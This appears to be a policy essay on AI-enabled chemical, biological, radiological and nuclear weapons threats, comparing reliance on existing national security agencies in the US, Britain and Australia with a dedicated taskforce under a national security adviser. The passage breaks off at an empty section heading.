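# AI-Enabled Weapons Threats: Are Existing National Security Institutions Enough, or Is a Dedicated Mission Needed?

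## What the threat is and which agencies deal with it today

An AI-enabled weapons threat is the danger that an AI system helps someone acquire, build or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Governments had agencies, treaties and emergency plans for such weapons long before general-purpose AI. This technology complicates their work because a model that helps a student with biochemistry might also help someone who wants to cause an epidemic. Officials and analysts disagree about whether existing agencies can handle this threat or whether it needs a dedicated one. Autonomous weapons, meaning drones and other machines that select targets on a battlefield, are a separate subject with its own law and diplomacy.

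### Basic terms

The abbreviation CBRN applies to weapons, the materials used to make them and incidents in which they cause harm. The 2018 nerve agent attack in Britain, which the UK government's *Eroding norms and emerging threats* (2025) attributes to Russia, was a CBRN incident. Many writers use "weapons of mass destruction" to mean the same thing, but the US legal term is broader. The definition on the FBI's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* page also includes ordinary bombs, rockets and grenades.

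The four kinds of weapon are less alike than their shared label suggests. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, point out that building a chemical weapon involves entirely different technical steps from engineering a virus that spreads between people. Testing whether a model could help with one therefore reveals little about whether it could help with the other. Hersman used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering these weapons.

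Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI system compared with what they could do using other sources. If a chemistry graduate completes a difficult task with a chatbot but fails at it with a search engine and a library, the chatbot has given uplift. A model that recites an encyclopedia entry on a dangerous subject gives almost none, even if the output looks alarming, because the person could have read the entry without it.

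A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Mythos 5, from the American company Anthropic, was a frontier model in the summer of 2026. A model stops being one when newer systems overtake it.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download. Parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Leading Chinese developers release models this way. After release, the developer cannot withdraw the model or monitor how people use it.

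A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for example, defines its "high" threshold for biology as capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Its researchers concluded in the summer of 2025 that they were close to that level, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*. Developers also define more severe thresholds. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) cites one that a model would cross by substantially helping moderately resourced states with their CBRN programmes. She expected models to come close to it soon.

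### The five stages of a weapons threat

A weapons threat can be divided into five stages: the intent to use a CBRN weapon, the knowledge to make one, the acquisition of materials, the weapon's production and use, and the consequences for the public and the services that treat and protect them. This division is useful because different agencies with different powers work at each stage. Real cases are less orderly. A state may hold the knowledge for decades before a leader decides to use it, and most of what a terrorist group attempts may fail at the middle stages.

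An AI model could contribute most directly to a weapons threat by supplying the knowledge needed to make or use a weapon. In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security warned that, as AI tools spread to the public, people with hostile aims could use them to work out how to produce and deliver a chemical or biological weapon, according to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats*. Scientists disagree about how serious this risk is and how soon it might materialise.

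AI has a less direct effect at the materials stage. Hersman and Nelson warn that it could help people evade export controls undetected. The control system is also vulnerable because much of it relies on lists of named substances and organisms. The UK government assesses that advanced analytical tools could create unanticipated hazards, which "undermines the concepts of defined lists of threat materials".

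Producing and using a weapon still takes physical work, and chatbots have been less help with that. The Homeland Security report described access to laboratory facilities as a remaining hurdle, but noted that remotely operated laboratories could lower it. Experts cited in a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer also described the gap between the digital and biological worlds as an important line of defence. The article notes that automated laboratories, which companies are trying to build, could begin to weaken that defence.

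AI probably changes little about why people want such weapons. It may change who learns of their intent, since a person who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon reveals something about that intent to the company that runs it. At the consequences stage, much of the interest in AI is defensive. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) lists better detection, decision-making and crisis response among the possible gains, but also the risk that states and non-state groups will have more sophisticated weapons.

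How much each stage matters depends on who is making the attempt. A government with laboratories and trained staff gains less from basic explanations than an individual does, but it can act on advanced advice that an individual could not use. Hersman and Nelson think that AI safety work has focused too much on the lone attacker with a pandemic virus and too little on state programmes and terrorist groups. The type of attacker also affects which agencies are relevant, since foreign intelligence services follow state programmes, whereas the police are more likely to notice a domestic lone attacker.

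### Who acts at each stage

Intelligence agencies watch for intent. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates 18 intelligence organisations. From 2005 it had a centre on the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which took on biosecurity during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, cut the centre back and moved its core functions into other parts of the office. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* says the centre was redundant because analysts elsewhere in the office already monitored weapons proliferation. The U.S. Code's *National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center* section still requires the president to establish such a centre and gives it the lead on intelligence about foreign biological threats.

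Police investigate suspected plots. The FBI describes itself as the lead federal agency for responding to threats from weapons of mass destruction, and it has had a directorate for these weapons since 2006. It also runs Joint Terrorism Task Forces, in which federal, state and local investigators work together, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Federal Bureau of Investigation*. In Britain the domestic intelligence service, MI5, works with Counter Terrorism Policing. The Australian equivalents are the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) and the Australian Federal Police.

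Before AI, no agency had much to do with the knowledge stage. Governments classify their own secrets and restrict exports of sensitive technical information, but they do not control published papers or textbooks. Testing AI models for dangerous knowledge is a new government job. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, shares this work with the national laboratories. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes their evaluations of chemical and biological risk, which draw on classified datasets.

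Britain's AI Security Institute has a standing capability to evaluate how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse, according to The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025). Australia's AI Safety Institute has a broader remit to monitor, test and share information on AI capabilities and harms. The Department of Home Affairs leads Australian policy on AI and national security and coordinates a multi-agency group on synthetic biology and AI, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*.

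Governments have had legal controls at the materials stage for decades. Export licensing officials decide whether sensitive chemicals, organisms and equipment may leave the country. The main exporting states coordinate their rules through the Australia Group, which Australia convened after Iraq used chemical weapons in 1984. Health and agriculture authorities regulate dangerous organisms at home. One newer control is gene synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check each order and the customer's identity.

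The screening rules are unsettled in both the United States and Australia. President Trump ordered a revised American policy by August 2025, but officials had still not produced it a year after that deadline, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. In May 2026 more than 125 AI experts, biosecurity experts and members of the public urged an Australian minister to act on screening under existing biosecurity law, in a letter that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) later released. Since they wanted existing law used, their letter is some evidence that a gap in screening does not necessarily mean that an institution is missing.

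Defence organisations supply specialist detection, protective equipment and trained units to deal with the production and use of weapons. Inside the country they normally support the police and civilian authorities. The UK government treats military defence capabilities and civil preparedness as complementary, and states that they "are not interchangeable". For example, even if a regiment can operate in a contaminated area, hospitals still need to be able to recognise the first unusual patients.

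Those patients belong to the last stage, where emergency management and health services take over. In the United States, these are the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the Department of Health and Human Services and many state and local bodies. Early warning also matters at this stage, and Homeland Security's science directorate is planning a wider biosurveillance effort with new testing sites, industry partnerships and dedicated staff, according to *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (Wilkinson, 2026). Australia would manage a major AI incident through its general crisis management framework. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* argues that, without a tailored plan, officials could fall back on arrangements for cyber incidents that are poorly suited to an AI crisis.

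The division of responsibility among US agencies has just changed. The 2024 report on AI came from Homeland Security's Office of Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, reports that this office no longer exists and that its staff, money and functions have moved to other parts of the department. A civil service coordinator replaces the assistant secretary who led it. Coyle, who writes a blog on chemical facility security, expects the work to lose influence as a result, although he considers some of the transfers sensible. For one of these, a budget summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats lists $38 million for radiation detection systems that Customs and Border Protection takes over from the office.

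The main bodies at each stage are listed below. Several work at more than one stage. In Australia and the United States, the states run much of the policing and emergency response.

| Stage | United States | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intelligence agencies, coordinated by ODNI; FBI | MI5, MI6 and GCHQ; Counter Terrorism Policing | ASIO; Office of National Intelligence; Australian Federal Police |
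| Knowledge (AI model testing) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation; national laboratories | AI Security Institute | AI Safety Institute; Home Affairs (policy) |
| Materials | Department of Commerce (exports); health and agriculture departments (pathogens); Customs and Border Protection | Export Control Joint Unit; Health and Safety Executive (pathogens); Border Force | Defence Export Controls; agriculture department (biosecurity); Australian Border Force |
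| Production and use | FBI; Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War | Counter Terrorism Policing; Ministry of Defence, including its laboratory at Porton Down | Federal and state police; Department of Defence |
| Consequences | FEMA; Department of Health and Human Services; state and local services | Cabinet Office; UK Health Security Agency; National Health Service and local emergency services | National Emergency Management Agency; federal and state health departments; state emergency services |

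No single agency is responsible for any row in the table, and the same is true of whole categories of weapon. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that no single US agency has ever been responsible for biosecurity, because the field ranges from laboratory safety to public health to diplomacy. Someone has to coordinate these agencies, and on security questions the national security adviser often does.

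### What a national security adviser does

A national security adviser counsels the head of government on security and coordinates the departments that deal with it. The post has more influence than legal power. A minister runs a department, controls a budget, uses powers granted by law and answers to the legislature for the results. An agency head commands investigators, scientists or soldiers. The adviser usually has a small staff, but can call the departments to a meeting, press them for a common plan and take an unresolved dispute to the president or prime minister. If a weapons plot were suspected, the adviser could not order a search or refuse an export licence, but could find out within a day why two agencies had each assumed that the other was handling it.

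In the United States, the president appoints the national security adviser without a Senate vote. The adviser directs the staff of the National Security Council, the forum in which the president and senior officials settle security policy. The adviser's influence depends heavily on their standing with the president. Marco Rubio formally became national security adviser in September 2026 while remaining Secretary of State, as Curtis reported in *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor* (2026), so he now coordinates departments that include his own. A taskforce that reported to him would have a very senior patron, but he would have unusually little time for it.

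Britain created the post of national security adviser in 2010, together with a National Security Council chaired by the prime minister. The adviser prepares the council's work and follows up its decisions across departments, while ministers remain answerable to Parliament for their departments. The prime minister also receives advice on AI through separate channels. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) refers to a Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and to an AI Taskforce with its own security adviser. Anyone proposing a new unit in Britain would have to explain how it would relate to these posts.

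In Australia, Kevin Rudd's government created the post of national security adviser in 2008, inside the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, but the title has not been in continuous use since. Ministers take the main decisions in the National Security Committee of Cabinet, the prime minister's department coordinates the officials, and the head of the Office of National Intelligence advises on intelligence. A proposal to put a taskforce under the national security adviser would have to specify which Australian official would oversee it, or include recreating the post.

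### The company in the middle

The agencies in the table developed when the main actors on the path to an attack were the would-be attacker, the suppliers of materials and the state. AI adds a private company at the stage where the attacker acquires knowledge. Someone who learned from library books in 1995 left almost no trace with anyone who could have intervened, whereas the company that trains, tests and operates a commercial chatbot may hold a record of the conversation.

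A company that hosts its own AI model has several powers that nobody had before. It can test the model for dangerous abilities before release and decide whether to release it at all. It can also block certain requests, reserve the more capable version for trusted partners, close an account or alert the authorities. It might notice a worrying pattern of questions well before a supplier receives an order or an informant speaks to the police. When an open-weight model runs on someone's own computer, the developer's influence ends at publication, so threats have to be caught at later stages, such as by suppliers or the police.

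AI companies and governments each have only part of the information they need to judge a threat. Hersman and Nelson write that companies lack classified intelligence on which states and groups are seeking weapons, while governments lack data on suspicious users and a full understanding of the models. A string of odd questions about a pathogen could come from a doctoral student or from a member of a group that an intelligence service has followed for years, and neither side can easily tell which.

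Government and industry still communicate through improvised channels. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and its safeguarded version, Fable 5, and the company restored access 18 days later after reaching an agreement with officials. The dispute concerned cyberattacks, where Hersman considers arrangements for sharing information more developed than in biology. She still describes the episode as a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went along.

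Britain and Australia face an additional difficulty because the companies with the most capable Western models are American. An Australian agency might have full authority over a suspect in Melbourne but no authority over the California company that holds the suspect's conversations. Hersman observes that most countries knew less about CBRN matters than the United States and Britain even before AI, and she expects the gap to widen because foreign governments have limited access to frontier models.

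### Two views and four questions

The existing-institutions view is that current agencies can handle AI-enabled weapons threats through their CBRN work, with better technical advice and clearer coordination where needed. The Australian government broadly takes this position in its National AI Plan, which leaves agencies and regulators responsible for AI harms in their own fields. The dedicated-mission view is that the threats need their own taskforce, with a named leader and access to the national security adviser. Its supporters point to gaps between agencies' responsibilities. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) says that Australia has regulators for AI in medical devices and aviation, but "no one is responsible" for the risks of general-purpose AI.

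Both sides agree that the police should keep investigating and hospitals should keep treating patients. They disagree on four questions. The first is how much AI changes the weapons threat, since a modest change would call for little reorganisation. The second is whether the existing agencies, some of which have lost staff, have the people and authority to take on the extra work. The third is who should receive and act on information from AI companies. The fourth is whether the dedicated bodies that governments have created for other dangers have worked.

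## The case that existing institutions are enough

Many people who think existing institutions are enough accept that a capable AI model could help an attacker. They argue that it helps mostly with knowledge, and that governments already have trained staff and legal powers for the other stages of a weapons threat. Several independent arguments support this view.

### The same weapon, whoever gave the advice

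A nerve agent harms the body in the same way whether its maker learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a retired weapons scientist. Detectors, protective suits, medical treatment and decontamination therefore work as well against an AI-assisted attack as against any other attack with the same agent, though the source of the advice still matters to investigators.

Dan Kaszeta, a specialist in CBRN defence, argued along these lines in European Security & Defence in February 2024. He observed that a terrorist attack with a toxic chemical differs from an industrial accident in intent and mechanism but does the same harm. He also thought defence had the better record, because protective measures kept improving for decades after weapons development stalled. He believed AI could extend that lead by predicting where a toxic cloud will travel or filtering out false alarms from sensor networks. The agencies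 that do this work today could adopt such tools without reorganising.

One objection is that AI might help someone design a weapon that current detectors and treatments do not cover. Kaszeta doubted that this would happen with chemicals, because many poisons already exist and most new compounds would make poor weapons. He was less sure about biology and only hoped that AI design was still some way off. After almost three years of rapid progress in AI, that hope is a weak basis for planning.

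AI could also change the number and size of attacks, even if each weapon works as before. A city with enough medicine for one small release might run out in a bigger one. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* likewise concludes that AI will alter the likelihood, severity and consequences of many types of hazard. The argument from effects is a good reason to rely on the same responders, but it does not show that they have enough staff or supplies.

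### The attacker still needs materials

An attacker with the necessary knowledge must still obtain materials and equipment, produce a working weapon and deliver it. A licensing officer can refuse an export, and a customs inspector can stop a parcel, without knowing that a chatbot advised the buyer. These controls also apply to people who use open-weight models.

Kaszeta gave several reasons to think the physical stages would remain hard. When he asked AI models how to make a molecule and what tools he would need, he found the answers interesting but not very useful. He noted that much of the best information from the old state weapons programmes is on paper in closed archives, so developers could not have trained their models on it. He expected terrorists to keep finding explosives and firearms far easier to use than nerve agents, regardless of what a chatbot told them.

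If he was right, better screening of orders and more inspectors would give governments more protection than an AI taskforce would. The May 2026 letter about gene synthesis screening in Australia called for something similar.

This argument has held up less well than the one about effects. Kaszeta tested the chatbots of early 2024, and controlled trials of uplift offer better evidence than one writer's questions. The controls also have gaps, because each supplier sees only its own orders, and a customer who spreads purchases across several companies may look ordinary to all of them. This problem could get worse if customers use a model to learn which purchases attract attention.

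Controls on materials are least effective against governments, many of which own laboratories and can buy what they need through state companies. Those who think existing institutions are enough can reply that countering state weapons programmes is already the job of intelligence services, diplomats and armed forces. AI may speed up such a programme, but analysts were tracking this kind of threat long before chatbots existed.

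### Australia's National AI Plan

Australia has made this reasoning official policy. Its National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025, relies on existing laws and agencies because, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the bodies that already oversee a sector can best judge AI's effects there, including any harm.

On security, the plan relies on three groups that already work together against terrorism and espionage. The Department of Home Affairs leads policy and works with the police and Australia's intelligence agencies, known collectively as the National Intelligence Community, to reduce the most serious risks from AI. The plan does not divide the work further, so presumably each would keep its current role.

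The plan's closest equivalent to a dedicated weapons body is the multi-agency group on synthetic biology and AI that Home Affairs coordinates. Synthetic biology is the design or redesign of organisms and their parts for new purposes, so the group works in the area where AI might contribute most to a biological weapon. Supporters of existing institutions can cite the group as proof that specialists from different departments can meet without a new institution. However, the plan mentions it only in passing, without describing its membership, budget or powers, and its title covers only one of the four kinds of CBRN weapon.

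The AI Safety Institute has a supporting role. It studies what the plan calls upstream risks, which come from a model's capabilities and how its developer built it, and downstream harms, which people experience when someone uses the model. If it found that a new model gave unusually good advice about pathogens, it would tell ministers and the relevant agencies, who would decide what to do. Existing regulators report gaps in the law to the institute.

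The institute is small and has no power to compel anyone. The Australian Government (2026) has given it A$29.8 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, and states that it will not be a regulator. By July 2026 it had started safety testing of frontier systems, according to GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026). This fits the view that existing institutions are enough, because the government has added the technical knowledge its agencies lacked without changing their responsibilities.

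### One set of arrangements for every emergency

If prevention fails, the plan relies on the Australian Government Crisis Management Framework, the document that determines which minister and agency take charge in a national emergency. It follows an all-hazards approach, which means using one set of arrangements to plan for the consequences of an emergency, whatever its cause. This appeals to planners because they can work out who will run the response, find hospital beds and speak to the public without having to guess which technology will cause the next disaster.

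The framework names a lead minister, a coordinating agency and a senior official for each type of hazard. The current list has 14 types, up from 12 before a revision in 2024, according to the Australian National Audit Office. AI is not among them, but an attack with a CBRN weapon would usually fall under one of the listed types. The table shows who would be responsible, based on the list kept by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

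| Type of event | Coordinating agency | Lead official |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected or declared terrorist attack in Australia | Department of Home Affairs | Commonwealth Counter-Terrorism Coordinator |
| Other domestic security incident | Department of Home Affairs | Deputy secretary for national security and resilience |
| Disease outbreak or hazardous material incident, other than terrorism | Federal health department | Chief Medical Officer |
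| Radiological or nuclear incident, other than terrorism | Australian Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety Agency | The agency's chief executive |
| Animal or plant disease | Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry | Deputy secretary for biosecurity |
| CBRN incident overseas that affects Australians | Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade | Deputy secretary for consular and crisis management |
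| Hazard that no existing plan covers | National Emergency Management Agency, by default | A deputy coordinator-general |

The last row matters to the existing-institutions view because the officials who wrote the framework expected surprises and provided a default leader for them until the government agrees on a more suitable one.

Naming a coordinator does not transfer anyone's powers. Under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework* (2024), ministers keep their statutory powers during a crisis and agencies still report to their own ministers. Officials also rehearse these arrangements. More than 260 partners from federal and state agencies took part in a three-day exercise in Canberra in June 2026, according to the National Emergency Management Agency's *Exercise Nexus 2026* (2026). The scenario combined monsoonal flooding in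 the north with events such as transport accidents involving radiological materials, so participants practised much of what they would do after a deliberate radiological attack.

The framework explicitly excludes prevention, a limit its supporters sometimes overlook. It sets out who is in charge once patients arrive, but not who should have stopped the plot, and most of the disagreement about AI is over prevention. Sorting events by type also depends on officials knowing what they are dealing with. An outbreak of unknown origin might begin under the Chief Medical Officer and pass to the Counter-Terrorism Coordinator once evidence of an attack emerged. That handover would be awkward even without AI, and the framework allows for it by letting the prime minister's department work with other agencies to choose a coordinator when hazards overlap.

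### The proposal for an AI crisis plan

Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler, of the Australian charity Good Ancestors, explain in their Open Forum article why cyber arrangements are poorly suited to an AI crisis, although a cyber incident is the nearest heading on the list. The framework defines a cyber incident as an event that threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its data. A chatbot coaching someone in making a biological weapon would not meet that definition, because no one has stolen data or broken into a system, and the chatbot is working normally.

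If an AI incident were wrongly classified as a cyber incident, the minister for cyber security would lead the response, officials would follow the cyber response plan, and the people involved would be experts in hacking. Grundy and Sadler want the government to add AI incidents to the framework as a separate category with a dedicated plan. China did something similar in February 2025, when it listed AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks in its national emergency plan.

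Much of Grundy and Sadler's plan consists of decisions that officials should make before a crisis, such as who can ask a company to restrict access to a model or withdraw an update, and what would happen to hospitals or banks that depend on the model. AI developers and data centre operators have little experience of Australia's emergency system, and Grundy and Sadler want them to become familiar with it before an emergency. They also call for direct lines to foreign governments, especially the United States, and for a review of the law on critical infrastructure so that it clearly covers the computing centres that run advanced AI.

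The objection is strongest for the period before an attack. Once people fall ill, or the police suspect a terrorist plot, the framework already has a suitable heading and the cyber plan is irrelevant. But suppose a company discovers that its model has been giving dangerous advice to thousands of users, and nobody knows whether any of them has acted on it. The most urgent step might be to change the model, and no heading in the table was written for that.

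A 2026 cyber incident involving OpenAI's technology tested the government's arrangements. It affected Services Australia, the agency that pays welfare benefits. In its rapid review, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet found that the government had well-designed and well-tested processes for malicious cyber activity, but that these "are not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Because officials were unsure how new the incident was, they did not consider its wider implications early on. The department also judged that OpenAI had disclosed the incident too slowly and in the wrong way.

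This supports Grundy and Sadler's prediction that AI incidents would end up in the cyber system and fit it poorly. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because no CBRN material was involved and health and counter-terrorism officials had no reason to take part. The review also recommends changes that a defender of existing institutions could support. These are better information sharing between agencies, new response plans from the agencies that lead on each hazard, and closer contact with AI companies, including staff exchanges. It also recommends that the government consider requiring companies to report AI safety incidents within a fixed time.

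An AI crisis plan would also be consistent with the existing-institutions view. Grundy and Sadler would add it to the current framework and use the current coordinating meetings. The government handled cyber incidents this way, adding an annex to the framework in 2023. It is unclear whether it will act in time on AI. In the National AI Plan, the government promises to consider how the framework should handle AI harms, but the last listed revision, in September 2025, made only "minor administrative updates", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

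### What Canberra changed in 2026

In 2026 the Australian Government added to its AI arrangements without changing who handles weapons threats. In March it responded to a Senate inquiry on AI by restating the National AI Plan. The response includes Home Affairs' assessment that AI "will almost certainly amplify and reshape existing national security risks" and might create unknown ones. The government therefore prefers to leave the work with current agencies even though it expects the threat to change seriously.

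Home Affairs made a similar argument about cyberattacks. It told other agencies that they did not need access to the most advanced models to stay secure and should concentrate on security basics they had long neglected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The same thinking applied to CBRN weapons would mean funding laboratories, disease surveillance and border checks before any new headquarters.

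The largest institutional change came on 15 July, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese created an Office of AI inside his own department. Its main task is to coordinate new national standards for AI. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page, these will cover energy and water use by large data centres and copyright protection for Australian creators. The page does not mention weapons. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese (2026) left responsibility for AI in defence and national security with the deputy prime minister, who is also the defence minister, and the minister for home affairs. The safety priorities the government announced a few days later covered areas such as privacy, consumer law and workplace safety, although ministers described the list as incomplete.

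The speech still creates a problem for the existing-institutions view. Albanese justified the new office by saying that AI affects every minister and department, and that the government had so far responded "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". Supporters of a taskforce say much the same about weapons. A defender of the current system could answer that security already has coordinators, in Home Affairs and the National Security Committee of Cabinet, whereas nobody had been in charge of data centres and copyright together. The distinction is reasonable, but the government has not made it explicitly.

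Australia may make further changes. Parliament appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, and national security is among the areas of law that might need reform, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026) reported that in September Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, said Australia lacked a formal early warning system for AI threats of the kind it has for cyber threats. She wanted security agencies to work with AI companies to spot risks early. Although she was speaking mainly about attacks on outdated computer systems, she described a gap in existing institutions and proposed that agencies like hers fill it.

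### The cost of another body

Some opponents of a taskforce mainly worry that it would take scarce experts from existing institutions. Few people understand both CBRN weapons and advanced AI, and fewer still have a security clearance. Suppose a defence laboratory employs four scientists who can judge whether a model's advice about a pathogen is accurate. If two of them join a taskforce in the capital, they will spend much of their time in meetings, and the laboratory will lose half its capacity for this work while the government gains no new experts.

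A new body might also duplicate existing work. Australia's AI Safety Institute already tests models, Home Affairs already convenes experts on biology and AI, and the intelligence agencies already assess who wants these weapons. A taskforce with a broad remit would want its own view on each of these. Several sets of officials could then ask companies similar questions about the same model.

Blurred responsibility may be more dangerous. If a police force receives a tip about a suspect, its officers know they must investigate. With a taskforce in place, they might wait for its assessment while the taskforce's staff assumed the police were already investigating. The taskforce would have no power to search a house, yet ministers and the public might blame it for a failure. This is one reason Australia's crisis framework leaves legal powers where they are and adds only a coordinator.

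The complaint about duplication holds only if someone is already doing the work. Supporters of a dedicated mission say that nobody is responsible for some tasks, such as combining a company's records of suspicious users with secret intelligence about the same people. A body that did only these tasks would duplicate very little. It could also borrow specialists for short periods, so the laboratory in the example would keep its scientists for most of the year.

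Responsibility is not clear today either. An Australian company that found a dangerous capability in its model could reasonably contact the institute, Home Affairs, the Office of AI or the police. Another body could reduce or add to this confusion, depending on its powers and size. The record of earlier coordinating offices is a better guide to its likely effect than general principles are.

### Hypothetical attacks and current weapons

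A taskforce could also draw attention away from weapons that states are using now. April Arnold and Al Mauroni (2026) make this argument about the United States in *Possible Is Not Plausible*. Arnold has worked on arms control and nonproliferation for 15 years, including the destruction of chemical weapons, and Mauroni has worked in military chemical and biological defence for 40 years. They complain that imagined AI-enabled bioweapons dominate the headlines while Russia uses chemical weapons in Ukraine and the Chinese military rethinks biological warfare.

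Arnold and Mauroni see this as part of a recurring cycle. During the Cold War, advisers with experience of weapons of mass destruction guided the debate. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, people from neighbouring or unrelated fields took over and produced untested scenarios about terrorists. When American forces found no such weapons in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, policymakers lost interest in the subject, although Russia, Syria, North Korea and Iran did not. Surprise attacks, improvised military responses and commissions of inquiry followed. They fear that AI is now reviving speculation by people without the relevant expertise.

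The distinction in their title between possible and plausible scenarios is central to the argument. A scenario is possible if nothing rules it out, but it is plausible only if someone has checked the assumptions it depends on, such as whether a group that wants a weapon could produce one. They think officials who plan around merely possible scenarios will spend large sums without reducing any real risk. In their view, the threats have changed form but have not become "more complex and dangerous".

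That last claim goes further than their evidence. Records of past attacks help us judge how often terrorists fail, but almost all of them predate capable AI models. If models remove an obstacle that stopped earlier groups, the old failure rate will be misleading. Finding out requires testing the models and the people who use them, which Arnold and Mauroni would seem to support, since they want assumptions to be stress-tested.

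Attention to AI does not always draw attention away from older threats. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in 2026 that the Trump administration aimed to rebuild American defences against biological weapons as fears about AI grew. Better disease surveillance would help against a natural epidemic, a Russian biological weapon or an AI-assisted one. Like Arnold and Mauroni, Hersman and Nelson want less focus on lone attackers and more on states, but they conclude that AI and weapons specialists need to work much more closely together.

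Arnold and Mauroni blame Congress and the executive branch for cutting trained staff, annual reports and specialist forums, and they say that speculation has taken their place. The traditional remedy would be to reopen the lost offices, but they do not think current politics allows it. They therefore begin with cheaper steps, recommending that medical, intelligence and chemical-biological defence experts talk to each other more often and that each important policy discussion include someone who can explain the technical facts to officials.

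Arnold and Mauroni also want decisions to draw on real cases. The University of Maryland runs a database of attempts by violent non-state groups to acquire or use CBRN weapons, but the US government stopped funding it in 2024 and the team can no longer maintain it properly. They suggest that AI companies serious about reducing risk could pay for such work. They welcome the council of former national security officials that Anthropic set up in 2025, but think it should include experts in biology or biological weapons.

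For the longer term, they would rely on existing parts of the Pentagon. They want the assistant secretary responsible for nuclear deterrence and chemical and biological defence to champion the subject and train a new generation of specialists. They want the Defense Threat Reduction Agency to teach policymakers how to question worst-case scenarios. They add that advice from companies and think tanks cannot permanently replace the expertise the government has lost.

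## The case for a dedicated taskforce under the national security adviser

Supporters of a taskforce are mainly concerned with prevention, which Australia's crisis framework leaves out. They complain that nobody is responsible for the whole path from a new AI model to an attempted attack, and they want a small unit under the national security adviser to take this on. Australian charities and American think tanks have developed most parts of this argument, often in support of other reforms.

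### A risk that no agency owns

Regulators usually handle AI one sector at a time, but a general-purpose chatbot belongs to no single sector because people can ask it about medicine, aviation and pathogens. Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors argues that the risk starts with the developer, so local businesses can do little about it. In Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), he compares making these businesses responsible to telling drivers to install their own airbags.

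A gap like this can persist even if every agency does its job, because each can reasonably assume that another will act. Suppose the AI Safety Institute notices that a new model gives unusually good advice about a dangerous pathogen. It assumes that Home Affairs will judge how much this matters. Home Affairs expects the intelligence agencies to warn it if anyone hostile is interested. The intelligence agencies know of no plot, so they leave the matter to the health department. The health department doesn't know about the model, and nobody decides what to do.

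The Australian Government agrees with part of this diagnosis. Its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) accepts that AI affects every portfolio and requires coordination. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources coordinated that response, consulting departments including Defence and Foreign Affairs. An industry department suits economic policy, but it has little standing to settle disputes between security agencies.

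The claim that "no one is responsible", published in The Strategist in September 2025, is now too strong. Since then, the National AI Plan has confirmed Home Affairs' lead on AI and national security, and the AI Safety Institute has begun work. But although Home Affairs leads on policy, the institute tests models and several agencies watch for plots, the plan still does not make any official answerable for the combined result.

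Naming a leader may not be enough either. Under the Department of Home Affairs' *Australian Cyber Response Plan*, cyber incidents already have a lead minister, and Australia has a National Cyber Security Coordinator. Officials were still slow to consider the wider implications of the 2026 OpenAI incident. Supporters of a taskforce can reply that the coordinator's remit was too narrow because it was built around hacking. Instead of creating a taskforce, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review in November, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). These leave each lead agency to reassess its own plans.

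Some gaps do clearly fall to an existing department. The May 2026 letter about gene synthesis screening, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released, asked the agriculture minister, Julie Collins, for immediate action from her department. But it took a letter from outsiders to raise a problem involving AI, DNA and weapons with her, and a taskforce would be expected to do that itself.

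### The Good Ancestors survey

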